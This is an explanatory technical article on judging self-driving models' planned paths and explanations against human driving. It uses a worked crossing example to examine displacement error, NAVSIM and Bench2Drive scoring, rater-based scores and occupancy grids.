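# Visualising and Evaluating Driving-Model Decisions Against Human Behaviour

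## How driving models decide and what can be compared with a human driver

A driving model is learned software that turns sensor data, or a description of the scene, into a driving decision. Its planner chooses where the car will go over the next few seconds and usually outputs a planned path, which is a list of positions, each with a time. Nobody can read the decision directly from the numbers inside the network, so engineers, safety drivers and passengers judge the software largely by displays: the planned path as a line over the road, a map of occupied space, a heat map over the camera image, or a line of text giving a reason.

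People often judge a driving model's decisions by comparing them with a human driver's. Many driving models learned from recordings of human driving, and a visualisation in which the model and the driver agree is reassuring. It is harder to tell how much this agreement reveals about the model's reasons, because that depends on which part of the model the visualisation comes from and which record of the driver it is compared with.

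### An invented scene at a crossing

The scene below is invented and simple enough to check by hand. A car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a straight road. A crossing with a pedestrian on it begins 22 m ahead of the front bumper. A queued car stands beyond the crossing, with its rear 30 m from the same bumper.

The human driver brakes at 2.5 m/s² for the pedestrian. A car at speed *v* under steady braking *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which is 20 m for the human driver, who stops 2 m short of the crossing. Model A brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 25 m. It rolls onto the crossing at about 3.5 m/s and stops 3 m past its near edge, 5 m behind the queued car. Model A brakes only for the queued car, so its path would be the same if the crossing were empty.

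| Time from start of braking | Human: distance, speed | Model A: distance, speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8.75 m, 7.5 m/s | 9 m, 8 m/s |
| 2 s | 15 m, 5 m/s | 16 m, 6 m/s |
| 3 s | 18.75 m, 2.5 m/s | 21 m, 4 m/s |
| 4 s | 20 m, stopped | 24 m, 2 m/s |
| 5 s | 20 m, stopped | 25 m, stopped |

For the first two seconds, the two cars stay within a metre of each other. A passenger who felt Model A brake then would probably assume it was stopping for the pedestrian.

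### Three designs and what each could show

The oldest of the three designs uses separate modules. One finds objects in the sensor data, another predicts where they will move, and a third plans a path among them. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that this division gives each module a clear objective and makes failures fairly easy to locate. However, each module can discard information from the sensor data when it passes its output to the next. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, add that an early perception error can grow as it passes through the later modules.

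Engineers can display whatever the stack's modules pass to one another: boxes around objects, their speeds, their predicted movements, and the candidate paths with the cost the planner gave each. If the planner receives only the object list, the list also limits the possible explanations for braking, because a pedestrian missing from it cannot have been the cause. But Model A's list could contain both the pedestrian and the queued car, and only the planner's costs or rules would show which of them caused the braking.

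Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved away from using many small modules. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes earlier modules that separately detected pedestrians, tracked cars and read traffic lights, and calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale.

An end-to-end network is trained as one system, from sensor data to driving decision, so errors in the final output can adjust every part of it. In the simplest version, camera pixels go in and steering commands come out, with no object list in between. Few current systems are this simple, and Guan and colleagues point out that many keep object lists, lane maps or occupancy maps (grids of the space around the car that estimate where something is) inside the network. They distinguish representations that only help the network learn, which engineers remove before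 the car drives, from those that stay available at run time.

Both kinds are auxiliary outputs, and even the second kind should be interpreted with caution. A network can produce a box around the pedestrian from the same internal features that feed its planner, without the planner using the box. The box is then good evidence that the network contained information about the pedestrian, but much weaker evidence that this information affected the braking.

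Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's vehicles now run on a model trained end to end, as Tesla's and Wayve's do. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of that model exchange embeddings, which are long vectors of learned numbers, along with a compact set of objects, attributes and road elements. The component that generates paths receives both, but a person viewing them on a screen could make sense only of the objects.

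A much smaller example is the open camera-only network in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). It has 68 million parameters, trains in under a day on one eight-GPU machine, and outscores two of NVIDIA's far larger models in NVIDIA's own simulator. KE:SAI lists the "copycat problem" among the key difficulties of training such networks. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network that imitates them can score well and look human for most of a drive by continuing the car's recent motion, with little use of the road ahead.

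The third design, the vision-language-action model, takes in images and produces both text and a planned path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, from August 2026, is a current example. As NVIDIA describes it, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model interprets video from up to seven cameras, and a 2-billion-parameter "action expert" converts the reasoning model's internal representation into a path. Developers can display the path, a written chain of causes, a short label for the manoeuvre such as "yield", and answers to questions about the scene with boxes around the objects they mention. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA says these outputs let developers link what the model observed to the action it selected, which makes decisions "easier to understand, critique and validate".

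Whether that promise holds depends on how the model's parts are connected. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the Alpamayo architecture. The language model takes in the camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes its reason word by word. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into accelerations and curvatures, which convert into a path. At every layer, it can draw on the language model's stored internal states for the images, the prompt, the recent motion and the written reason. The written reason can therefore influence the path, but the images can also influence it without going through the reason. The architecture alone is not enough to tell which of them mattered on a given occasion.

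Hu and colleagues distinguish this single-model arrangement from dual systems, in which a slow language model advises a faster planner. Waymo uses a dual system. It considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and uses one for semantic hints. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is physically clear, the language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to take another route.

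In all three designs, the planner shown on screen may not make the final choice of path. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law. According to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report in the Japanese business magazine 日経ビジネス電子版, NVIDIA's in-car design has a classical stack and a reasoning model each generate a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. If the screen always showed the reasoning model's explanation, that explanation would sometimes be for a path the car did not take.

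### Four records of the human

The most common record is the logged human path, which gives a driver's timed positions in the same scene. It is precise and easy to collect, and it can be compared with a planned path using displacement error, the distance between planned and logged positions at the same moments. It doesn't show what alternatives the driver had or why the driver chose that path. Guan and colleagues describe a logged path as what one driver did under one history of interactions, not necessarily the best path available. Another careful driver at the crossing might have stopped at 17 m.

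The driver recorded in a log may not be human. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, present a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult driving segments, whose recordings mix manual and autonomous driving. They also note that on nuScenes, an older dataset, simply continuing the car's past motion can do well without any camera images, so the test can reward copycat behaviour.

Gaze is the second record. An eye tracker measures where a driver's eyes point, and researchers combine many of these measurements into a gaze map. This comes closer to what the driver was attending to, but looking at something is different from using it. People notice pedestrians at the edge of vision, and they sometimes look straight at one without registering it. Gaze also doesn't show what the driver concluded about an object. The human at the crossing might look at the queued car, judge that it doesn't matter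 yet, and brake for the pedestrian, but the gaze map would still highlight the queued car.

A logged path doesn't show how good the alternatives were, so some datasets add human ratings of candidate paths. For WOD-E2E, a motion model generated up to 64 paths for a critical moment in each scene, and an automatic filter cut them to a small, varied set. Trained raters then picked three and scored each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when faults combine.

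A new model's path is then scored on how close it is to the three rated paths. Each rated path has a tolerance rectangle around its position at 3 seconds and another at 5 seconds, and the rectangles are larger when the initial speed is higher. If the new path is inside the rectangle, it gets the rated path's full score. Outside the rectangle, the score falls exponentially. Only the best match among the three rated paths counts, the scores at the two times are averaged, and the minimum score is 4. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) applies this measure to Alpamayo 1.5.

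Model A is a useful test of this score. At an initial speed of 10 m/s, the tolerance along the road is about 3.8 m after 3 seconds and 6.8 m after 5 seconds. Model A is 2.25 m and 5 m beyond the human at those times, which is within the tolerance. If the raters gave the human's path a 10, Model A's path also gets a 10, even though the car is standing on the crossing. It would still get a 10 if the raters had also scored a path just like Model A's and marked it down for safety and legality, because only the best match counts.

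Even a finer score would have limits. WOD-E2E's raters could step forward through the recording and see how every other road user went on to move, which no driver can do. Guan and colleagues add that preference labels depend on the instructions given to raters and on how the scene is framed. The score also covers only the path, so full marks for a smooth stop don't show which object the rater thought the stop was for.

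Only the fourth record, stated reasons, addresses that directly. Sometimes the driver gives the reason, but often an annotator supplies it after watching the recording. In NVIDIA's description of the work, annotators are asked to identify the causal actors and keep the label consistent with the intended manoeuvre. When Alpamayo 2 Super writes such labels itself, its default inputs include the car's later path. A reason written with knowledge of the outcome will nearly always fit that outcome, but it may still name the wrong cause. Drivers are better placed than annotators to explain their own actions, but people also tell stories afterwards that make their actions look sensible.

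### Plausible and faithful explanations

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, define an explanation as information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. This definition does not require the reason to be the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision.

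Suppose Model A slows for the queued car while its screen displays "slowing for the pedestrian". The displayed explanation is false, but it is plausible because it matches what the human driver would say and probably what an annotator would write. "Slowing for the queued car" would be faithful, but many viewers would take it for a mistake.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those that people marked. Comparing a driving model's explanation with a human driver's gaze or stated reasons also measures plausibility, so a close match is compatible with any degree of faithfulness. Measuring faithfulness requires an intervention test, in which someone changes the evidence or the model's stated reason and checks whether the decision changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders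 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps the 2020 definitions, treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds the sensible requirement that the test must be able to refute the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences. After a crash, for example, an investigator who found "slowing for the pedestrian" in Model A's records would look for a fault in the brakes, even if the model had never decided to slow.

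In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a model's text can agree with its driving even when the text's meaning has little effect on the driving. They ran three vision-language-action models in a driving simulator and first checked whether each model's text agreed with its driving. ORION, which writes a scene description, a list of important objects and a driving decision before it plans, agreed best, in 74 to 100 percent of cases depending on the situation and the distance. They then took a text that ORION had produced when it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. The planned distance over the next 3 seconds shrank in 81.9 percent of steps, by 0.44 m on average. When they shuffled the text's words into nonsense, the distance shrank in 81.4 percent of steps, by 0.43 m. Replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" nearly doubled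 the effect.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Its text agreed with its driving less often than ORION's did, but inserting a sentence about a pedestrian or a car shortened its planned path, and inserting one about accelerating lengthened it. The simulator's images differed from the real-world footage it had trained on, which probably made the text affect its driving more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds and rely on the direction of the effects.

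## Comparing the model's planned path with the path a human drove

To draw a planned path over a human one, software needs the positions on both paths at the same moments and in the same coordinates. In WOD-E2E, the Waymo dataset of rare driving situations that Xu and colleagues describe, the origin is the centre of the car, and the axes point forward and left. Each path has four positions per second for five seconds. To show the paths from above, the software then only has to plot both on a map of the lanes, crossings and nearby road users.

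*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws the car as a red rectangle pointing up the page and its path as a green line with a dot every half second. Only the spacing of the dots shows speed. Without the dots, the paths of the human and Model A in the crossing scene would be two overlapping straight lines, and a viewer could tell only that one was longer.

Even the length of a drawn path can mislead. Song and colleagues' paths start at the middle of the rear axle, which in an ordinary car is nearly 4 m behind the front bumper. Model A stops with its front bumper 3 m past the near edge of the crossing but its rear axle just short of that edge, so a line drawn for the axle would end before the crossing and look like a safe stop. Drawing the car's whole outline at its final position avoids this problem.

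To draw the paths on a camera image, the software must also calculate where each position falls in the image, using the camera's position and angle on the car and the properties of its lens. WOD-E2E supplies this information for all eight cameras. On a flat road, a point at distance *d* from a camera at height *h* appears *f* × *h* / *d* pixels below the horizon, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels.

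If a camera is 1.5 m above the road, directly over the front bumper, and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the human's position after 4 seconds, 20 m ahead of the starting point, appears 75 pixels below the horizon. Model A's position, at 24 m, appears 62.5 pixels below it. Those 4 m are the difference between waiting for the pedestrian and standing on the crossing, but they take up only about 12 pixels in the image, whereas 1 m to the side at 20 m would take up 50. A camera overlay therefore shows differences in steering between the planner and the human much more clearly than differences in braking.

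### Displacement error

Displacement error reduces the overlay to a number. Let *p*ₖ be the planned position and *h*ₖ the human's position at the *k*-th of *n* moments, and let |*p*ₖ − *h*ₖ| be the straight-line distance between them. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are then:

ADE = (|*p*₁ − *h*₁| + |*p*₂ − *h*₂| + … + |*p*ₙ − *h*ₙ|) / *n*

FDE = |*p*ₙ − *h*ₙ|

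Many papers call the same distance "L2 error".

If a Model B in the same crossing scene brakes harder than the human, at 3 m/s², it stops after 16.7 m, more than 5 m short of the crossing.

| Time | Human | Model A | A's error | Model B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8.75 m | 9 m | 0.25 m | 8.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 s | 15 m | 16 m | 1 m | 14 m | 1 m |
| 3 s | 18.75 m | 21 m | 2.25 m | 16.5 m | 2.25 m |
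| 4 s | 20 m | 24 m | 4 m | 16.7 m | 3.3 m |

Model A's ADE is (0.25 + 1 + 2.25 + 4) / 4 = 1.875 m, and its FDE is 4 m. Model B's ADE is about 1.71 m, and its FDE is 3.3 m. The scores are close, but after 4 seconds Model A is 2 m onto the crossing and still moving, while Model B has stopped safely. Over the first 3 seconds their errors are equal because Model A is always as far ahead of the human as Model B is behind, and the error is an unsigned distance.

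A shorter test would not show the difference. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) measure the error of planners in highway work zones at 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. They also report the collision rate, the share of frames in which the planned path runs into an obstacle's labelled box. Model A would do well on both measures, because after 2 seconds it is 1 m from the human driver's position and still 6 m short of the crossing.

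The reference path can change too. On WOD-E2E, *FROST-Drive* (2026) defines ADE as the average distance to the candidate path that human raters scored highest, and *SUV* (2026) measures displacement from the highest-rated path at 3 and 5 seconds. A motion model generated those candidates, so an "ADE" on this dataset may be the distance to a path that nobody drove.

### Why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

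An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded moment and compares its planned path with the one the human drove. The next frame shows the road from where the human drove, however bad the plan was. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, so the planner's earlier mistakes affect its next input.

This matters most when the planner's input includes the car's speed and acceleration, as it usually does, because the planner can then match the human's path exactly without perceiving what the human reacted to. In a frame recorded half a second after the human begins to brake for the pedestrian, the input already includes the human's deceleration of 2.5 m/s². A planner with no camera that continued that deceleration until the car stopped would reproduce the rest of the human's path and have an ADE of zero. If the same planner took control while the car was still travelling at a steady 10 m/s,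 it would never begin to brake.

Small errors also build up. Suppose a planner drifts 10 cm to the left every second. In an open-loop test, it is 40 cm off after 4 seconds, but it starts again from the human's path at the next frame. In a closed-loop test, it is 2 m off after 20 seconds, and by then the camera shows a view that is rare in the human driving data used for training. Guan and colleagues note that after even a slight deviation, the logged path may no longer be feasible or desirable.

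Other road users are another source of disagreement, because in a log they react to the human driver. If the recorded car had rolled onto the crossing as Model A does, the pedestrian might have stepped back, but the log records only what the pedestrian did in front of a car that stopped.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop driving quality. In that year's challenge on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from recorded drives, the method that ranked first in the open-loop test did poorly in closed loop. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes.

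*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why it was so easy to score well on nuScenes. About three quarters of its scenes involve simple straight driving. Most planners tested on it also received a direction command that researchers had derived from the endpoint of the human's path, so their input already contained information about the path they were compared with.

Open-loop tests still have some use. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by a Waymo team which found that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fall predictably as data and computing power grow. The relationship did not hold between different architectures. Open-loop error is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of the same planner than for comparing unrelated planners on a leaderboard.

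### NAVSIM's rules

NAVSIM keeps the recorded sensor data but no longer uses the human path as the target. The planner receives camera images, optional laser scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and a direction from the lane map (left, straight or right). It outputs a fixed 4-second path, which a simulated car follows on a map of the scene while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner receives no new images during the simulation, so this is still an open-loop test, but the simulation can show whether the planned path leads to a crash.

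The resulting PDM Score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, an earlier rule-based planner. It combines five scores between 0 and 1:

PDM Score = collision × road area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision score is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The road-area score is 0 if the car leaves the drivable surface. These two scores multiply everything else, so a 0 in either makes the whole score 0. Progress is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what the rule-based planner could safely cover. The time-to-collision score is 0 if, at any step, keeping the same speed and heading would soon make the car hit something. Comfort depends on limits for acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

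In the crossing scene, suppose the pedestrian has walked clear of the lane by the time Model A arrives, and the rule-based planner covers 20 m in 4 seconds. Model A gets full marks for progress, while Model B covers 16.7 m and gets 0.83. If both get full marks for everything else, Model A scores 1 overall and Model B about 0.93. If the pedestrian is still in front of the car, Model A scores 0. Which model scores higher depends on how fast the pedestrian walked, because none of the five scores measures whether the car gives way at a crossing. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the score also does not account for stop signs and traffic lights.

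On NAVSIM's standard test, the human paths scored 94.8 out of 100. Driving on at constant speed and heading scored 20.6, a network given only the car's motion and the direction scored 65.6, and the best sensor-based planners scored 84.0. The gap between the last two scores is evidence that seeing the road helps on this test, unlike on nuScenes. The human score is high partly because Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which the human scored below 80, in part to get rid of labelling errors. They also removed scenes in which constant speed scored above 80. On the full data, the human paths scored 91 and constant speed scored 79.

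By January 2026, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) had reached 94.6, almost the human score. It scored higher than the human drivers on progress (91.6 against 87.5) because it covered more ground, and lower on collisions (99.1 against 100) because it sometimes crashed, which the human drivers in these scenes never did. Nearly equal totals are therefore weak evidence that a planner and a human drive alike.

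NAVSIM's second version adds scores for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and another kind of comfort. It also uses the human driver as a standard again. *PriorEye* (2026) explains that if the human driver scored 0 on a rule in a scene, every planner gets full marks for that rule in that scene. This is a sensible way to filter out faulty labels and rules that don't fit the situation. But if the recorded driver actually ran a red light, a planner could run it too without losing marks.

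The second version also tests how planners cope away from the human's path. It includes synthetic camera views from positions the car might have reached, which shift and rotate the recorded viewpoint. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the combined score for these views is weighted towards those closest to the planned endpoint, then multiplied by the score for the original scene. A planner that relies on being where the human was should do worse on this test. However, the planner makes only one plan from each view, so mistakes cannot build up as they could over a long drive.

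### Do the rules predict closed-loop driving?

Dauner and colleagues tested 151 planners, 37 rule-based and 114 learned, in the nuPlan simulator. The planners received perfect information about their surroundings instead of camera images. For every type of planner, the PDM Score correlated better with closed-loop results than a score based on displacement and heading errors did. The closed-loop runs lasted only 15 seconds and mostly used replayed traffic, but using traffic that reacted to the car changed the correlation little.

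Wang and colleagues looked for the same relationship in published results for camera-based planners. They compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light.

They found seven planners with both a displacement error and a driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, although the seven pairs in their table give about −0.14. A reliable error measure would give a correlation close to −1, since smaller errors should go with better driving. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD, a well-known planner from 2023, had the smallest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

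The PDM Score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Of its parts, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and collision had the lowest, at 0.45. All eight planners had similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5, so the low correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

The planner SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, road area and time to collision, but came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they think led to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. That explanation is weak because, by their own description, the scoring rules they used for this comparison put slow driving into a separate efficiency figure and relax the time limit.

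The correlation of 0.90 also calls for some caution. It comes from only eight planners, which differ in cameras, training data and network size, and the same planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs. Wang and colleagues note that a correlation across different planners may not hold among versions of one planner. The result supports using NAVSIM to choose which planners to test in closed loop, but not as a replacement for that test.

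### When the simulator steers

Closed-loop results can also misrepresent a planner. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined how Bench2Drive turns a planned path into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates two steering angles, one towards a point about 4 m along the planner's path and one towards a target point on the prescribed route. If the route angle is smaller, or the car is far off course, the controller uses the route angle instead of the planner's. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames.

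Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off and repeated the test on a standard subset of 10 routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route successfully. The score of VAD, another widely cited planner, barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A baseline that ignored every sensor, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route's target points scored 48.57 under the default rules.

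Someone watching an overlay of UniAD's planned path during the original test could also have seen the path point one way while the car went another. The car's sensible steering would then have been evidence about the controller rather than the planner.

The target points were a separate problem. They were usually about 5 m ahead of the car in training, but in the test UniAD typically received one about 65 m ahead. Matching the test's target points to those in training, while keeping the steering fix, raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32.

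Bench2Drive's comfort score rewarded cars for standing still. Its limits come from recordings of human driving, but the code applied them at the wrong sampling rate and compared angles in degrees with limits in radians, so almost any movement counted as uncomfortable. The score also counted comfortable seconds, so a stuck car kept adding to its score. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the calculations and scored comfort by distance travelled, the correlation fell to 0.06.

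The steering fault does not by itself invalidate Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.90. UniAD already ranked last of their eight planners on both tests, so lowering its score further would not change the ranking. Of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, only UniAD and VAD used the default controller, but they did not examine six of the planners in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

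### Paths that people rated

Rules don't capture everything that makes driving good, so Xu and colleagues score a new path by how close it is to three paths that people have rated. They call this the Rater Feedback Score. The raters work in a viewer that shows camera images, a map, labelled road users and the candidate paths. Xu and colleagues describe the raters as trained experts, but don't report how many there were or how often two of them agreed.

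Labellers first choose a scene's critical moment. They look for the earliest frame in which the event is visible, and are instructed to pick one where the recorded car has already begun to respond. Xu and colleagues intend this to prevent a bias from the car's earlier motion. However, it may also allow the shortcut described above, because the planner receives the last few seconds of motion, which can already include the start of the right response.

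The raters choose their three paths from a set of usually fewer than 12, which includes the leftmost, middle and rightmost options. At least one of the three must be appropriate driving. The best path in every scene scored at least 6, the minimum score at which Xu and colleagues consider a path safe and feasible. The other two are often deliberately worse, so the labels also show what not to do.

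The tolerance rectangle around a rated path is four times as long as it is wide. At 10 m/s the sideways limit is about 0.95 m after 3 seconds and 1.7 m after 5 seconds. Let *s* be the rated path's score, and let *r* be the larger of the new path's two errors, along the road and to the side, each divided by its limit. Outside the rectangle, the new path gets:

*s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1)

A path 10 percent beyond the limit of a path rated 10 therefore gets about 7.9, and one at twice the limit gets 1.

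If the raters gave the human's path at the crossing a 10, Models A and B would both score 10. Model B is 2.25 m behind the human after 3 seconds and 3.3 m behind after 5, well within the limits, so this measure separates the two models even less than ADE does. If all three rated paths stop for the pedestrian, a car that never brakes, drives over the crossing at 10 m/s and hits the queued car has a calculated score close to 0, but it still gets the minimum of 4.

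This makes the differences between real planners hard to interpret. Six methods that Xu and colleagues compare have averages between 7.54 and 7.99. An average could hide a few disastrous plans, each counted as a 4, among many good ones. According to *SUV*, the overall figure is the mean across 11 types of scene, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the score behaves as they expected. They trained a baseline planner on difficult scenes, then gave it more cameras, then let it generate several paths, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22, 7.30 and 7.39. This order is encouraging, but it supports the score only if each change really improved the driving. Their dataset is open-loop because simulating the sensors realistically would take too many resources, so they could not check this by letting the planner drive.

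Across 19 submitted planners, lower displacement error was only weakly correlated with higher rater scores. WayNet had one of the smallest errors but a lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had one of the best rater scores despite a larger error than many. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) compared three planners and found that the two measures agreed. Its single-camera planner had an average displacement error of 1.40 m and a rater score of 7.765, while two competitors had errors of 1.48 m and 1.49 m and rater scores of 7.688 and 7.645. Three planners with such similar results are not enough to show whether the measures generally agree, especially as the errors and the rater scores come from different parts of the dataset.

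### Choosing between two paths

Song and colleagues began by observing that human drivers lose marks under NAVSIM's second set of rules, with human paths in the standard test averaging 0.90 out of 1. Their lane-keeping average was 0.87, because the rule allows a car to be more than half a metre from the lane's centre for at most 2 seconds. A driver who moves over to pass a stopped vehicle can easily break it. Progress also averaged 0.87, because people slow down for reasons the rule-based reference planner doesn't account for.

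To find out which paths people prefer in such cases, Song and colleagues built 5,730 pairs, each containing the human's path and an alternative from a fixed collection. In one group, one path keeps to its lane and the other leaves it but makes more progress. In the other, the alternative makes more progress than the human's path.

The paper's main author, who has more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs alone and by eye. The human's path was randomly placed as A or B, and the author discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Having one labeller makes the labels consistent, but they represent one expert's taste, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters.

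NAVSIM's rules picked the preferred path in 41.4 percent of the test pairs, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Song and colleagues looked for scenes where the rules seemed to fail, so this figure does not show how often the rules agree with people in general. The formula they give also lacks the filter that removes a planner's penalty when the human broke the same rule. With the filter, the human in these pairs would not be penalised for leaving the lane, so the figure probably applies only to the unfiltered score.

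Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to choose between the paths. It receives a wide camera view, a separate map for each path, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. The researchers also tried drawing the paths on the camera view, but the maps gave more reliable results. The trained model, also called DriveCritic, agreed with the author in 76.0 percent of pairs, compared with 55.2 percent for GPT-5 without special training.

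Displacement error, a much simpler method, would have scored slightly higher than DriveCritic on this test. It always ranks the human's path first, because that path's distance from itself is zero, and the author preferred the human's path in 78.2 percent of the pairs (608 of the 663 about lane keeping and 304 of the 503 about progress). This result reflects the makeup of the pairs more than the quality of displacement error, which could not choose between two paths that a human did not drive. DriveCritic can make such choices, but this test contains none of them.

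A related concern is that DriveCritic may have learned partly to recognise what a human-driven path looks like, because Song and colleagues marked the human's path as the better one in the lane-keeping training pairs. They labelled the remaining pairs with GPT-5, which matched the author's choices 82 percent of the time. DriveCritic's choices also depended partly on the order of the two paths. When Song and colleagues swapped the order, it made the same choice in 81.8 percent of pairs.

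*DriveJudge* (2026) later tested another AI judge on 862 of the DriveCritic pairs, after removing those without a clear preference. If the 862 came from the 1,166 test pairs, other researchers found no clear winner in about a quarter of the pairs that the original author had considered clear.

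## Occupancy maps and redrawn scenes

To understand why a planned path stops short of a crossing, a viewer needs to see the software's estimate of what is on the crossing. The oldest way to compute and draw that estimate is the occupancy grid, which the roboticists Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced in 1985. It divides the ground around a vehicle into equal square cells, each holding the probability that something is there.

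A grid of 10,000 cells has 2^10,000 possible combinations of full and empty cells. No computer can consider them all, so the standard method updates each cell separately. It converts the cell's probability *p* into log-odds, *L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because separate pieces of evidence can then simply be added:

*L*(new) = *L*(old) + ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) − *L*₀

Here *r* is the probability based on the latest sensor reading alone, and *L*₀ is the log-odds of the estimate before any readings. If that estimate is 0.5, *L*₀ is 0.

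In the crossing scene, suppose the sensors take three readings of the cell where the pedestrian is standing. Two give a probability of 0.7 that the cell is occupied, and the third gives 0.4.

| Reading | Added to log-odds | Total log-odds | Probability | Visible on a screen that draws cells above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.7 | +0.847 | 0.847 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.7 | +0.847 | 1.695 | 0.845 | Yes |
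| 0.4 | −0.405 | 1.289 | 0.784 | No |

After the third reading, the pedestrian disappears from the screen. But the planner may not apply the display's cut-off. If it uses the probability itself, it gives the cell only about 7 percent less weight than before.

The cut-off also hides the difference between empty and unknown cells. A cell behind a parked van gets no readings and stays at 0.5, while a cell that the sensors have repeatedly found empty might be at 0.02. Both are blank on the screen, although a careful planner should treat them differently.

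The update rule has weaknesses too. It treats every reading as new evidence, so a reflection that causes two false readings is counted twice. It also assumes that the cell's contents don't change. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 40 cm cell in less than 0.3 seconds, so the third reading might be lower only because the pedestrian has left the cell.

### Learned occupancy and predicted occupancy

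A neural network can learn the whole conversion from sensor data to occupancy, in three dimensions if necessary. 钛媒体's *四大工程秘密*, an article from the Chinese technology press, describes how Tesla's older software did this. Its Occupancy Network projected images from several cameras into a three-dimensional grid and estimated which cells were occupied. Other parts of the software detected lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and the planner received the results.

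Developers often make training labels for such a network by merging laser scans from a whole recording, since a surface hidden at one moment may be visible at another. Some space stays hidden throughout. Labelling it as empty would teach the network to show hidden space as free, so developers usually leave it out of the training or give it its own category.

A planner also needs predictions of where things will be when the car arrives. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) describes P3, a driving model that predicts occupancy up to 5 seconds ahead. It takes in ten laser scans of an area 140 m long and 80 m wide, plus a detailed map of lanes, crossings and traffic lights. It outputs top-down grids with cells 40 cm wide, one grid for every half second from the present onwards.

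P3 has separate layers for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It also divides vehicles by how they relate to the car's route, because a parked car needs less clearance than an oncoming one. The network predicts each later grid by adding a learned correction to the scores behind the earlier ones. These scores are similar to log-odds. The method resembles the older update rule, but the correction is a prediction of movement instead of a sensor reading.

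The training labels record what occupied each cell at each of those times. The penalty for a cell is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the network gave the correct answer. If a pedestrian was in the cell, an estimate of 0.784 gives a penalty of 0.24 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. Nearly all cells are empty, so training concentrates on the empty ones that the network gets most wrong.

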